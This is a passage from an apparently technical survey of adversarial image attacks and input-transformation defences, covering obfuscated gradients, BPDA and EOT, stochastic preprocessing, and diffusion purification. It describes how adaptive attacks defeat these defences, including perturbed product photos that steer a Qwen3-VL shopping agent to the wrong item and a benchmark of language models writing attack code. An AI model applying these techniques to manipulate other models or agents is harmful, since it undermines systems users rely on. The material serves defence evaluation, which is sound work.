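| FUSE | 9.4 | 10.1 | 25.4 | 54.6 | 12.2 |

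JPEG compression at quality 10 raised accuracy on the first two older designs to within half a point of what clean images gave after the same treatment. Learned removal did almost as well and degraded the images less, since clean images still gave 93% accuracy after it. A low-pass filter alone was less consistent. It barely helped against provably unlearnable examples on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy from 3% to 56%, compared with 63% for clean images.

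FUSE withstood the low-pass filter and learned removal. Accuracy after the filter would have been 57% without the random deletion of frequency bands during training, so that step accounts for most of the resistance. FUSE was less resistant to JPEG. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 25% at quality 50 and rose to 55% at quality 10, about the same as for provably unlearnable examples, although Cai and colleagues describe it as near random guessing across a wide range of qualities. Their description fits better on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where accuracy stayed below 10% at every quality from 10 to 90.

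The near-total failures in the table also occur only when every training image carries a perturbation. When FUSE protected 90% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the network reached 82.9% accuracy, compared with 82.6% when it trained on only the clean 10%, so the protected images had almost no effect. A model that has already learned from other data is much harder to disrupt. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model on FUSE images, it reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 90.5% after fine-tuning on clean images.

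The removal methods in these tests all predate FUSE. Someone who has collected protected pictures can keep them until a method designed against FUSE appears. Hönig and colleagues identified the same disadvantage for artists.

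## Tests against attackers who account for the transformation

A defender who uses an input transformation, like an artist who cloaks a picture, chooses a method first, and an adaptive attacker can then respond to it. Tests with adaptive attackers are harder to run than tests with attackers unaware of the transformation, because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence.

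### Why an attack can fail against a weak defence

A defence that rounds pixel values to three bits turns both 0.35 and 0.351 into 2/7, or about 0.29. Since a tiny change to the input almost never changes the output, the derivative is zero almost everywhere. PGD has no direction to follow, so it stays where it started, and the tester records almost the same accuracy as on clean images. But a change of 8/255 would raise the 0.35 pixel to 0.38, which rounds to 3/7. The model may therefore be as easy to fool as before, even though the tester's search failed.

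Athalye and colleagues call this problem obfuscated gradients and describe three causes, any of which a designer can introduce unintentionally. Rounding and similar steps leave the gradient missing or wrong. A random transformation gives a different gradient on each draw, so a step that suits one draw may not suit the next. When a defence cleans the image in a long loop, the gradient is a product of many derivatives, so it can shrink towards zero or become extremely large.

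Replacing every rounding step with a smooth one does not guarantee a useful gradient. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) traced a severe case of gradient masking, in which a model lacks useful gradients, to a fully differentiable convolutional network placed in front of the classifier.

### Approximate and averaged gradients

To compute a gradient, software runs the image forward through the model and then works backwards from the loss to the pixels. Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, leaves the forward pass alone, so the loss is still that of the real defended model. On the backward pass it replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation. A transformation $g$ should leave the picture looking much the same, so the simplest approximation is to treat it as if it did nothing:

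$$\nabla_x L\big(F(g(x)), y\big) \approx \nabla_z L\big(F(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

This gradient is wrong in detail, but it only has to point roughly uphill. The linear filter $P$ from the earlier derivation shows why it often does. If $v$ is the network's gradient at the filtered image, the true gradient is $Pv$, while BPDA uses $v$. For a filter that keeps some frequencies and deletes the rest, a small step along $v$ changes the loss in proportion to

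$$v^\top P v = \|Pv\|_2^2,$$

which is never negative. The part of the step in the deleted frequencies is wasted, but it does not point the attack the wrong way. Because each step is less accurate, BPDA often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation on the forward pass as well worked much less well or not at all. The attack would then be optimising against a model that nobody uses.

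Expectation over transformation, or EOT, deals with randomness. The attacker looks for a perturbation that works on average over the possible transformations $t$, and estimates the gradient from $m$ random draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(F(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L\big(F(t_j(x)), y\big).$$

With 30 draws, the random error in this estimate is about five and a half times smaller than with one.

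An attacker only needs to approximate the rounding step in JPEG, because converting the colours, shrinking the colour channels and applying the DCT all have ordinary derivatives. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a differentiable JPEG that rounds normally on the forward pass and ignores the rounding on the backward pass. Its gradient reflects what JPEG does to colour, which would be missed if the whole of JPEG were treated as the identity.

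### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues applied these ideas to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their methods withstood attackers with full knowledge, but none offered a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and five of those seven altered the input before classification. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, each under the conditions its paper had set.

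The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of four of these five before and after the new attacks. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move an image towards more probable ones. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in earlier tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, quilting and related transformations | ImageNet | over 60 (strongest) | 0 |
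| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |

The last three rows use an l-infinity budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 model on 1,000 random ImageNet images. They aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class and succeeded every time. They counted an attack against random resizing as successful only if the model was wrong on all ten random draws. The defence's designers had tested an attacker who prepared for a small fixed set of resizings, but had dismissed preparing for many more as computationally impossible.

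The perturbation budget for the first row is uncertain. The paper's text equates a root-mean-square change of 0.05, on pixel values from 0 to 1, with a relative l2 length of 0.01, but these figures cannot both be right. An image's own root-mean-square value is at most 1, so a relative length of 0.01 allows a change of at most 0.01. The paper's summary table gives 0.005, which would fit. Accuracy therefore fell to 0% at a typical change of either about 1 grey level (0.005) or about 13 (0.05). The larger change would be a relative length of roughly 0.1 on an ordinary picture, somewhat above the 0.06 in the earlier tests by Guo, Rana and colleagues.

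The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The model from Mądry's group kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30%, so adding the encoding made the model easier to attack. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used to train the thermometer-encoded model.

### JPEG and noise in front of a web agent

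Simple transformations work no better with current models. Lin and colleagues built a shopping agent on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts images. The agent sees a web page with five products and has to choose the one it was asked for. The attacker controls the photo of one wrong product and tries to make the agent pick that product. The perturbation can change each pixel value by up to 64/255, which is plainly visible, but two annotators recognised the perturbed products at least as accurately as the clean ones.

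With JPEG at quality 60, the agent chose correctly on about 90% of clean pages and on 40.0% of 60 pages attacked by someone who did not know about the defence. When the attacker optimised through JPEG, accuracy on attacked pages fell to 8.3%. With added Gaussian noise, it fell similarly, from 39.6% to 12.1%. Sixty pages is a small sample, but the 95% intervals for JPEG (28–52% and 2–17%) do not overlap.

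The first JPEG figure is already low, partly because some of those perturbations had been optimised to survive the compression, resizing, noise and blur common for pictures on the web. An attacker can therefore prepare for transformations in general without knowing which one the defender uses.

### Too little randomness

EOT turned out to be unnecessary against many random defences. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) repeated earlier attacks on five defences without EOT, so each step used a single random draw. The table gives attack success rates in percent and the number of gradients the attacker computed.

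| Defence | Gradients with EOT | Success | Gradients without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 99.0 |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Random removal of activations | 5,000 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Detection using added noise | 4,000 | 100 | 4,000 | 96.1 |
| Discontinuous activations | 100,000 | 100 | 40,000 | 98.4 |

The last defence is not random, but earlier attacks on it relied heavily on averaging. Gao and colleagues give the budget for random cropping as a root-mean-square change of 0.05, the larger of the two figures in the 2018 paper.

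PGD can work without EOT because it already takes many steps. If each step is small enough and uses a new random draw of the transformation, the errors from individual draws tend to cancel over the attack. Gao and colleagues tested this on a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. They allowed 50 gradient computations per image and a perturbation budget of 8/255. An attack with ten steps and five draws per step and an attack with 50 steps and one draw per step both succeeded on 100% of images when any wrong answer counted, and on 99.0% when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer.

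Averaging gradients over random draws (EOT) helps when the defence is random enough. Against Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, an attack using 1,000 gradients had a targeted success rate of 34.8% without EOT and 40.3% with ten draws per step. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* reports that a randomised ensemble of diverse models can also defeat PGD when the attack doesn't use EOT.

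Attacking the earlier defences was therefore much easier than it had seemed. An attack on random resizing needed 200 gradients instead of 30,000, and no special technique.

### Training the model to tolerate the transformation

A defender could respond with much stronger randomness. The model would then misclassify many clean images, so designers usually train it on transformed ones. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. They call a model $F$ invariant to a random transformation $t_\theta$ if

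$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x)$$

for every image and every draw $\theta$. A perfectly invariant model gives the same answers as it would with no transformation at all, including on attacked images, so the transformation can't protect it.

The theorem in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* makes this precise for a very simple classifier. Each input is a single number $x$, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. The defence adds a random number $\theta$ with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier outputs the sign of $x + \theta - k$. The attacker can shift $x$ by up to 1.

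The theorem assumes that the defence has this additive form, that training can only move the threshold $k$, and that the defender takes a majority vote over many draws only after training. It also fixes the noise and the budget at the values above. Under these assumptions, moving $k$ from 0 towards its best value of 1 strictly increases clean accuracy and the chance that the defended and undefended classifiers agree, but strictly lowers robust accuracy. The majority vote then restores the undefended classifier exactly.

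Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of correctly classified inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The last column of the next table uses the more common definition, the share of all inputs that the model classifies correctly under attack. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct inputs that survive the attack | All inputs correct under attack |
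|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50 |
| Noise added, $k = 0$ | 71.1 | 70.4 | 50 |
| After training, $k = 1$ | 76.0 | 65.8 | 50 |
| After training and voting | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50 |

The last column is the same in every row, so in this example the noise does not protect a larger share of inputs from the attacker. The third column rises only because the classifier gets more inputs wrong before the attack begins, and those inputs are excluded from the count. This supports the conclusion by Gao and colleagues that the apparent robustness of random preprocessing comes from the errors it introduces.

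The exact tie depends on the budget being 1. With a budget of 1.5, the trained classifier would be right on 36% of all inputs under attack, compared with 31% without the defence. With a budget of 0.5, it would be right on 64%, compared with 69% without the defence. A single noisy answer can therefore raise or lower accuracy, and voting removes the difference in both cases.

The theorem does not cover deep networks, so Gao and colleagues also ran experiments on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They attacked a ResNet-34 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using a defense that took a vote over 500 copies of each image with added Gaussian noise. At a noise level of 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost never worked on a model that had not been trained on noise. After training on noise, the model classified noisy images much better, but the attacks also succeeded far more often.

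This does not contradict the guarantee from randomised smoothing. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an l2 length of up to about 12, far beyond the radii of up to 3.0 in the ImageNet results of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

### Large random combinations

BaRT, which Edward Raff and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses far more randomness than a single crop or rotation. It picks at random from 25 types of transformation and applies them in random order with random settings. According to Gao and colleagues, nobody broke it until 2022, when Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues did so with a complicated adaptive attack. The three years without a successful attack were weak evidence that BaRT was secure, because it was very hard to test.

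Gao and colleagues tested a smaller version of the defence, with up to six transformations instead of the full set of 25: noise, two kinds of blur, a swirl, rounding, and the random deletion of up to 95% of the image's Fourier coefficients. The deletion is a direct attempt to disrupt frequency structure. Training the ImageNette model on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack success rate also rose to nearly 100%. Adding transformations did not always strengthen the defence, and Gao and colleagues suggest that rounding may weaken the effect of the others.

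Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that combines a model's intermediate representations of an image at multiple noisy resolutions. A shrunken copy of the image keeps only its coarse content, so a perturbation would seem to have to work at several scales at once.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, November 2024) reported that the defense's randomness and its way of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking. Standard adaptive attacks with a budget of 8/255 reduced its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

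An earlier version of the same evaluation had a bug that made the perturbations ten times larger than the defence's stated limit. The figures above come from the corrected version, in which the defence kept some robustness, but much less than adversarial training provides on CIFAR-10.

### What the defender still gains

Few real attackers know everything about a system, so defenders can argue that a transformation is worthwhile if it makes attacks harder. Gao and colleagues accept this argument when the attacker can make only a limited number of queries to the model. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a summary for general readers, they explain that randomness adds noise to the attacker's search. They give no figures, and they warn that an attacker may be able to work out which transformations the defender uses and then average over them without further queries.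 An attacker facing a fixed transformation such as JPEG can also search low frequencies, as Guo, Frank and Weinberger did. Transformations stop many attacks transferred from other models, though Sharma's low-frequency perturbations got past several preprocessors.

Lin and colleagues tested an attacker who expects JPEG compression but doesn't know its quality setting. They perturbed 126 photographs containing text, with a budget of 8/255, and asked Qwen3-VL-8B questions about them. Without a defence, accuracy was 22.8%. With JPEG compression at quality 20, accuracy was 66.9% when the attacker had prepared for qualities between 60 and 95, and 57.1% when that range extended down to 10. Heavy compression still helped a great deal, but an attacker who optimised for quality 20 alone might do more damage.

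A transformation can still provide some protection when the attacker optimises through it. Lin and colleagues cite results from PRAC, an earlier study of attacks on shopping agents, in which JPEG at quality 75 cut the attack success rate against Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%. When the attacker optimised through JPEG, the rate rose to 53.3%, still 40 points below the undefended rate. The linear filter formulas predict this pattern.

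A preprocessor can also be trained against adaptive attacks. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, first showed how badly older designs fail. They placed each of three learned preprocessors in front of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked the combination as a whole at 8/255. In the table, which gives accuracy in percent, HGD is the type of denoiser that won the 2017 NeurIPS competition, and JATP is their own method.

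| Preprocessor | No attack | PGD | PGD with a different loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.38 | 43.29 | 43.27 |
| APE-G | 82.54 | 27.35 | 30.68 |
| HGD | 82.64 | 7.86 | 10.23 |
| NRP | 82.43 | 13.71 | 17.72 |
| JATP | 83.65 | 41.65 | 42.75 |
| JATP, trained together with a classifier | 82.45 | 43.89 | 42.99 |

The older preprocessors made the model much easier to attack. A denoiser is itself a neural network, so the attacker can exploit it to fool the classifier. In one measurement, the attacked images' average l1 distance from the originals rose from 7.51 to 18.68 after preprocessing, which was supposed to reduce it.

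JATP repairs most of this harm, but it adds little to the classifier's own robustness. Zhou and colleagues tested three adversarially trained classifiers with three attacks each. Compared with using no preprocessor, the basic version of JATP lowered accuracy under attack by 0.5 to 2.7 points in all nine cases, though it raised accuracy on clean images by up to 1.3 points. With the jointly trained version, accuracy under attack ranged from 2.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher. Zhou and colleagues trained this version with one classifier and tested it with others, so these results don't show how well the original pair would perform.

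### Automated evaluation

Designing an adaptive attack takes expert work, and many defences are never tested with one. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) turned known techniques into building blocks and searched for the strongest combination against each defence. The search partly rediscovered some attacks that experts had designed by hand and improved on others. It could only combine existing kinds of building block, so experts still had to devise new ones.

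Language models can write the attack code, and Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure how well the models do this. The researchers narrowed 612,495 papers to 211 suitable defences with public code, and managed to run those from 46 papers. Some had several versions, which brought the total to 51 real implementations. The researchers added 24 defences from a self-study course, where experts had rewritten them to be easy to analyse.

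An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed images within the budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the perturbed images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones. The table combines success rates in percent from the March 2025 version and the July version, which Carlini and colleagues published the same year.

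| Agent | Course exercises | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Best combination of agents | 87 | 37 |

The defences that survived were not necessarily robust. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real implementations running in the required form, obtained gradients for 22 and succeeded against 11. In the March tests, no model defeated any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. Carlini and colleagues caution that success on the benchmark is not a definitive break, since they may have simplified a defence or chosen poor settings for it. The scores are for models from mid-2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to current agents' abilities.

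Newer work also automates attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents devised attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that defences should at least be tested against this kind of automated research.

*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a toolkit that screens for gradient masking before it runs computationally intensive attacks. Talluri reports that the screening was right in 92% of the cases it flagged. That figure excludes masked defences the screening missed, which are the most likely to mislead a tester.

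### Checks for a credible evaluation

A defender should settle every detail of the defence before the final test and state a claim that others can check, including the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows. If the defence changes afterwards, someone has to design a new adaptive attack for it. Athalye and colleagues also advise against limiting the attacker's computing time, because doubling the time an attack takes does not make a defence more robust.

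They list several signs that the attack has failed, even though the defence may be weak:

- A single gradient step does more damage than many steps.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with access. Transferred perturbations reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained thermometer encoding to 67%, although its designers had measured 80% against an attacker with full access.
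- Random guessing within the budget finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack much more successful.
- The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the perturbation, when the attacker could replace the whole picture.

Passing these checks does not prove that a defence is robust, so the evaluation also needs a strong attack and a fair comparison:

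- Testers should begin with well-tuned standard attacks, as Gao and colleagues recommend, and add BPDA or EOT where the defence calls for them. They should also check whether running the attack for longer does more damage. Lin and colleagues extended theirs from 60 iterations to 180 for this purpose.
- If the defence is random, testers should score the finished perturbation on new draws, using the same voting rule as the deployed system.
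- Testers should count an image as safe only if it survives every attack. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, each one alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them leaves none.
- The comparison should include the same model without the transformation, which is how Zhou and colleagues discovered that preprocessors could do harm. It should also include simple transformations that cost about as much clean accuracy, as in the tests by Lin and colleagues.
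- Testers should measure the finished perturbations to confirm that they are within the budget, which would have caught the bug in the first evaluation of the multi-resolution ensemble.

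## Diffusion models that remove perturbations by frequency

The learned preprocessors in those tests turned an attacked image into a cleaned one in a single pass. Diffusion purification instead adds random noise until the noise swamps the perturbation, then uses a generative model to rebuild a plausible image from what is left. Weili Nie and colleagues introduced the method as DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). A defender can put a diffusion model that someone else trained in front of an unmodified classifier.

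### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to generate images by undoing noise. After $t$ steps of adding noise to an image $x$, the result is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise. DiffPure stops adding noise much earlier, at a step $t^*$ where much of the picture survives.

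Under a common noise schedule, 100 steps out of 1,000 reduce $\bar\alpha_t$ to about 0.90. With the usual scaling of pixel values from −1 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 43 grey levels relative to the image. The usual CIFAR-10 budget lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels.

To go back, a neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise, which gives an estimate of the clean image:

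$$x_{0|t} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

This estimate is blurry when the image is very noisy, so the sampler removes only part of the noise, makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner image, and repeats. Most samplers also add a little fresh noise at each step, so purifying the same image twice gives two different results.

### How much noise to add

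The noise has to be strong compared with the perturbation but weak compared with the picture. Pei and colleagues, who measured how damage from attacks grows with frequency, express the second condition as a signal-to-noise ratio at each frequency:

$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(u,v) = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,|x(u,v)|}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,|\epsilon(u,v)|}.$$

The noise is equally strong at every frequency, but the amplitude of a natural image falls roughly as $1/f$. If the image is 32 times as strong as the noise at 2 cycles, the two are equal at 64 cycles, and the noise is stronger above that. Doubling the noise lowers the crossover to 32 cycles. Covering a larger perturbation takes more noise, so the model has to generate more of the image's fine detail.

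Pei and colleagues also derive how far the noise turns the phase of each wave. The variance, in squared radians, is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-1/\mathrm{SNR}_t^2}} - 1.$$

The typical error is about 4 degrees at a ratio of 10 and about 23 degrees at a ratio of 2. The approximation is unreliable near a ratio of 1, where it goes to infinity.

Tests of DiffPure on ImageNet show the trade-off. The attack was PGD at 4/255 on a ResNet-50. Here $t^*$ is the fraction of the full noising process that is applied.

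| $t^*$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.96 | 40.63 |
| 0.3 | 72.85 | 48.24 |
| 0.4 | 61.71 | 41.67 |

Adding more noise improves robustness at first, but eventually the model loses so much of the picture that accuracy falls with or without an attack. But in their own tests of DiffPure, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024, *ADBM*) found that robustness kept rising as they added noise, while clean accuracy kept falling. The best amount of noise evidently depends on the images, the attack and the range tested.

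Noise that is stronger than a perturbation on average may still be weaker at some frequencies. In the example above, the noise has a strength of 43 grey levels, more than five times that of a perturbation of 8 grey levels whose energy is spread evenly across frequencies. If the attacker concentrates the same energy in the lowest 1/64 of the frequency coefficients, the perturbation's amplitude there is eight times larger, equivalent to 64 grey levels. The perturbation is then stronger than the noise at these low frequencies, where the image is also stronger than the noise.

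### Keeping the input's low frequencies

Pei and colleagues argue that DiffPure disturbs parts of the image that the attack had barely touched. Their own method, FreqPure, runs the same two stages but corrects the model's estimate at every reverse step. It takes the Fourier transform of the estimate and of the attacked input, and copies the input's amplitudes at low frequencies:

$$\hat A = H\,A_{\text{input}} + (1-H)\,A_{\text{estimate}}.$$

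The filter $H$ is 1 within a chosen distance of zero frequency and 0 elsewhere. FreqPure constrains phase more loosely because the attack disturbs it at all frequencies. At low frequencies, it clips the estimate's phase to within $\delta$ of the input's phase, and at higher frequencies it leaves the estimate's phase unchanged. It then transforms the result back into pixels and continues to the next step.

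The best settings on CIFAR-10 keep only the amplitudes within a radius of 3, which covers 25 of the 1,024 coefficients in each colour channel, and the phases within a radius of 2, which covers nine. The phases can change by up to 0.2, which is about 11 degrees if the unit is radians.

The next table compares robust accuracy in percent. The CIFAR-10 classifiers are large WideResNet-70-16 networks and the ImageNet ones are ResNet-50s. The adversarially trained column gives the model that did best under PGD in each comparison.

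| Dataset and budget | Attack | Adversarially trained | DiffPure | FreqPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | PGD | 69.97 | 51.13 | 62.50 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | AutoAttack | 66.56 | 66.06 | 78.13 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | PGD | 89.62 | 82.97 | 87.89 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | AutoAttack | 82.32 | 83.06 | 89.84 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | PGD | 39.11 | 48.24 | 59.77 |

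FreqPure classified 92.52% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 71.88% of clean ImageNet images correctly. It beat DiffPure in every comparison. Whether it beats adversarial training depends on the attack. An attacker can choose the more effective of the two attacks, so each defense should be judged by its lower score. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the lower score is 62.5% for FreqPure and 66.6% for the adversarially trained model. FreqPure leads under the l2 budget and on ImageNet, though the ImageNet attack ran for only 20 steps, compared with 200 for PGD on CIFAR-10. All these purifier tests used 512 images, so a score near 62% has a margin of error of about four points either way.

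The method was designed to preserve image content, but most of its measured gain is in robustness. With the smaller WideResNet-28-10, removing both frequency corrections lowered clean accuracy from 92.19% to 91.79% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 77.35% to 71.68%. Copying the amplitudes without restricting the phases left robust accuracy at 77.35% but lowered clean accuracy to 89.07%.

### Weighting the noise

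Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, keep FreqPure's corrections and also change the noise that the first stage adds. They divide the input's spectrum into eight bands, calculate the average magnitude $M_i$ of each, and give weaker bands more weight:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{M_i^{\gamma} + \epsilon_0}.$$

The constant $\epsilon_0$ prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ (best between 1.6 and 1.8) controls how sharply the weights differ. An inverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a map $W$ with one value per pixel, which multiplies the Gaussian noise: $\epsilon_t = W \odot \epsilon$. This is meant to put more noise into the weak high-frequency bands, where perturbations do the most damage relative to the image.

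By these formulas, however, the weighting cannot do that. Multiplying independent noise by a map makes it stronger at some pixels than at others, but the pixels remain independent of one another. The expected power of such noise is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\mathcal{F}(W\odot\epsilon)(u,v)|^2 = \sum_p W(p)^2$$

at every frequency $(u,v)$. It is as flat as before. To favour high frequencies, the method would have to multiply the noise's Fourier coefficients by the weights instead. Any benefit from the published version must come from where in the picture the noise falls.

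That benefit is small in the experiments. Adding the weighted noise to DiffPure raised clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a little over one percentage point, or about six of the 512 test images. FreqPure's corrections alone raised them by about five points. The next table gives accuracy in percent for the full method.

| Dataset and classifier | Budget | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
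| CIFAR-10, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 8/255 | 94.14 | 91.02 | 92.19 | 88.67 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 92.57 | 61.32 | 78.69 | – |
| ImageNet, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 4/255 | 73.10 | 67.30 | 68.90 | 67.30 |

The CLIP scores look extraordinarily high, since attacks at 8/255 lowered them by only about two to five points on CIFAR-10. Several details suggest that the attack was weak. PGD ran for ten steps with ten random draws per step, compared with 200 steps and 20 draws in Pei's CIFAR-10 tests. BPDA did more damage than PGD on CIFAR-10 despite its cruder gradient, whereas in Pei's tests on a WideResNet, PGD did more damage by about 30 points. The AutoAttack tests used the standard version rather than the one for random defences. Huang and colleagues report that more PGD steps made little difference to the purifiers, but extra steps do not help an attacker whose gradients are poor.

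The l2 results from PGD are even less informative. With ten steps of 0.007, the attack could move at most 0.07 from its starting point, although its budget was 0.5. The undefended CLIP model kept 55.86% accuracy under this attack but 0% under AutoAttack.

### Frequency attacks that ignore the purifier

*Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* tested whether ordinary purification works against perturbations built in the frequency domain. Its attacks on Fourier magnitudes, phases and pixels penalise the l2 size of the change instead of capping it. The loss includes only the classifier, so the attacks don't account for the purifier. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent for the attack that changes magnitudes, phases and pixels together, with $t^* = 0.15$.

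| Classifier | Clean | Clean, purified | Attacked | Attacked, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.69 | 70.08 | 1.04 | 64.26 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.47 | 75.94 | 0.07 | 74.67 |
| Swin-B | 84.57 | 78.81 | 0.00 | 77.25 |

Purification undid nearly all the damage to the two transformer models (ViT-B/16 and Swin-B), even though the perturbations against them lay in the middle and low frequencies. The perturbations were probably small enough for the noise to cover them at those frequencies too. In the paper's comparison, purified models also did better than adversarially trained ones, but the attacker optimised directly against the adversarially trained model and ignored the purifier.

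*Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) removes perturbations by frequency without a diffusion model. It uses a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a half-size average and three sets of fine differences (horizontal, vertical and diagonal). Unlike a Fourier coefficient, each wavelet coefficient corresponds to a particular place in the image. A transformer network extracts features from the image and from the fine differences at three scales, combines them and outputs a denoised image. Pramanick and colleagues considered deleting the fine differences, where they saw most of the damage, but classifiers need that detail.

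The method then retrains the classifier on denoised images. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), a ResNet-34 kept 83.29% accuracy under PGD and 84.06% under FGSM. Without the retraining, the figures were 74.81% and 71.71%. On the two simpler datasets of handwritten digits and clothing, accuracy under PGD was 98.37% and 88.57%. The paper reports no adaptive attack. FGSM, which takes one step, and PGD, which takes many, do almost the same damage, as one would expect if the attacker never optimised through the denoiser.

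### What stronger attacks found

Attacking a diffusion purifier properly takes a lot of computation, because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, and each step runs a large network. Storing all the intermediate results also takes too much memory. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) adds that the gradient can vanish or explode over so many steps, and that the purifier's randomness makes it noisy. Early evaluations therefore relied on BPDA, which avoids computing the purifier's gradient.

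Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether BPDA was the strongest option. Their alternative uses a surrogate denoising process that removes the same total noise in fewer steps, so that the attacker can differentiate through all of it. In Pei's comparison on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, which kept the defence and the budget the same, DiffPure scored 81.45% under BPDA, 63.60% under AutoAttack and 56.84% under PGD with the surrogate. Li, Sun and colleagues used full gradients and many random draws to reduce DiffPure's robust accuracy to 45.83%.

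*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors even in attacks that were supposed to use exact gradients. To save memory, these attacks store the image at each step and recompute the other intermediate values during the backward pass. In some implementations, rounding made the recomputed steps run at slightly different diffusion times from the originals. Others missed part of the gradient when the purifier used the input again during denoising. *DiffBreak* fixed these problems and ran up to 128 random purifications in parallel for each gradient estimate.

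They also prove a theorem, which they interpret as showing that a standard attack through the purifier changes the diffusion model's parameters. The attacker actually controls the input, and through it the path that denoising takes, while the weights stay fixed. They are still right in practice that the diffusion model is one more network to fool, as the denoisers in Zhou's experiments were.

#### Averaging can hide a weakness

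An attacker facing a random defence usually averages gradients over many draws. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail. Suppose half of an image's possible purifications give a wrong answer if the attacker brightens a patch, and the other half if the attacker darkens it. The gradients cancel, so the averaged attack makes no progress, even though brightening the patch would succeed half the time.

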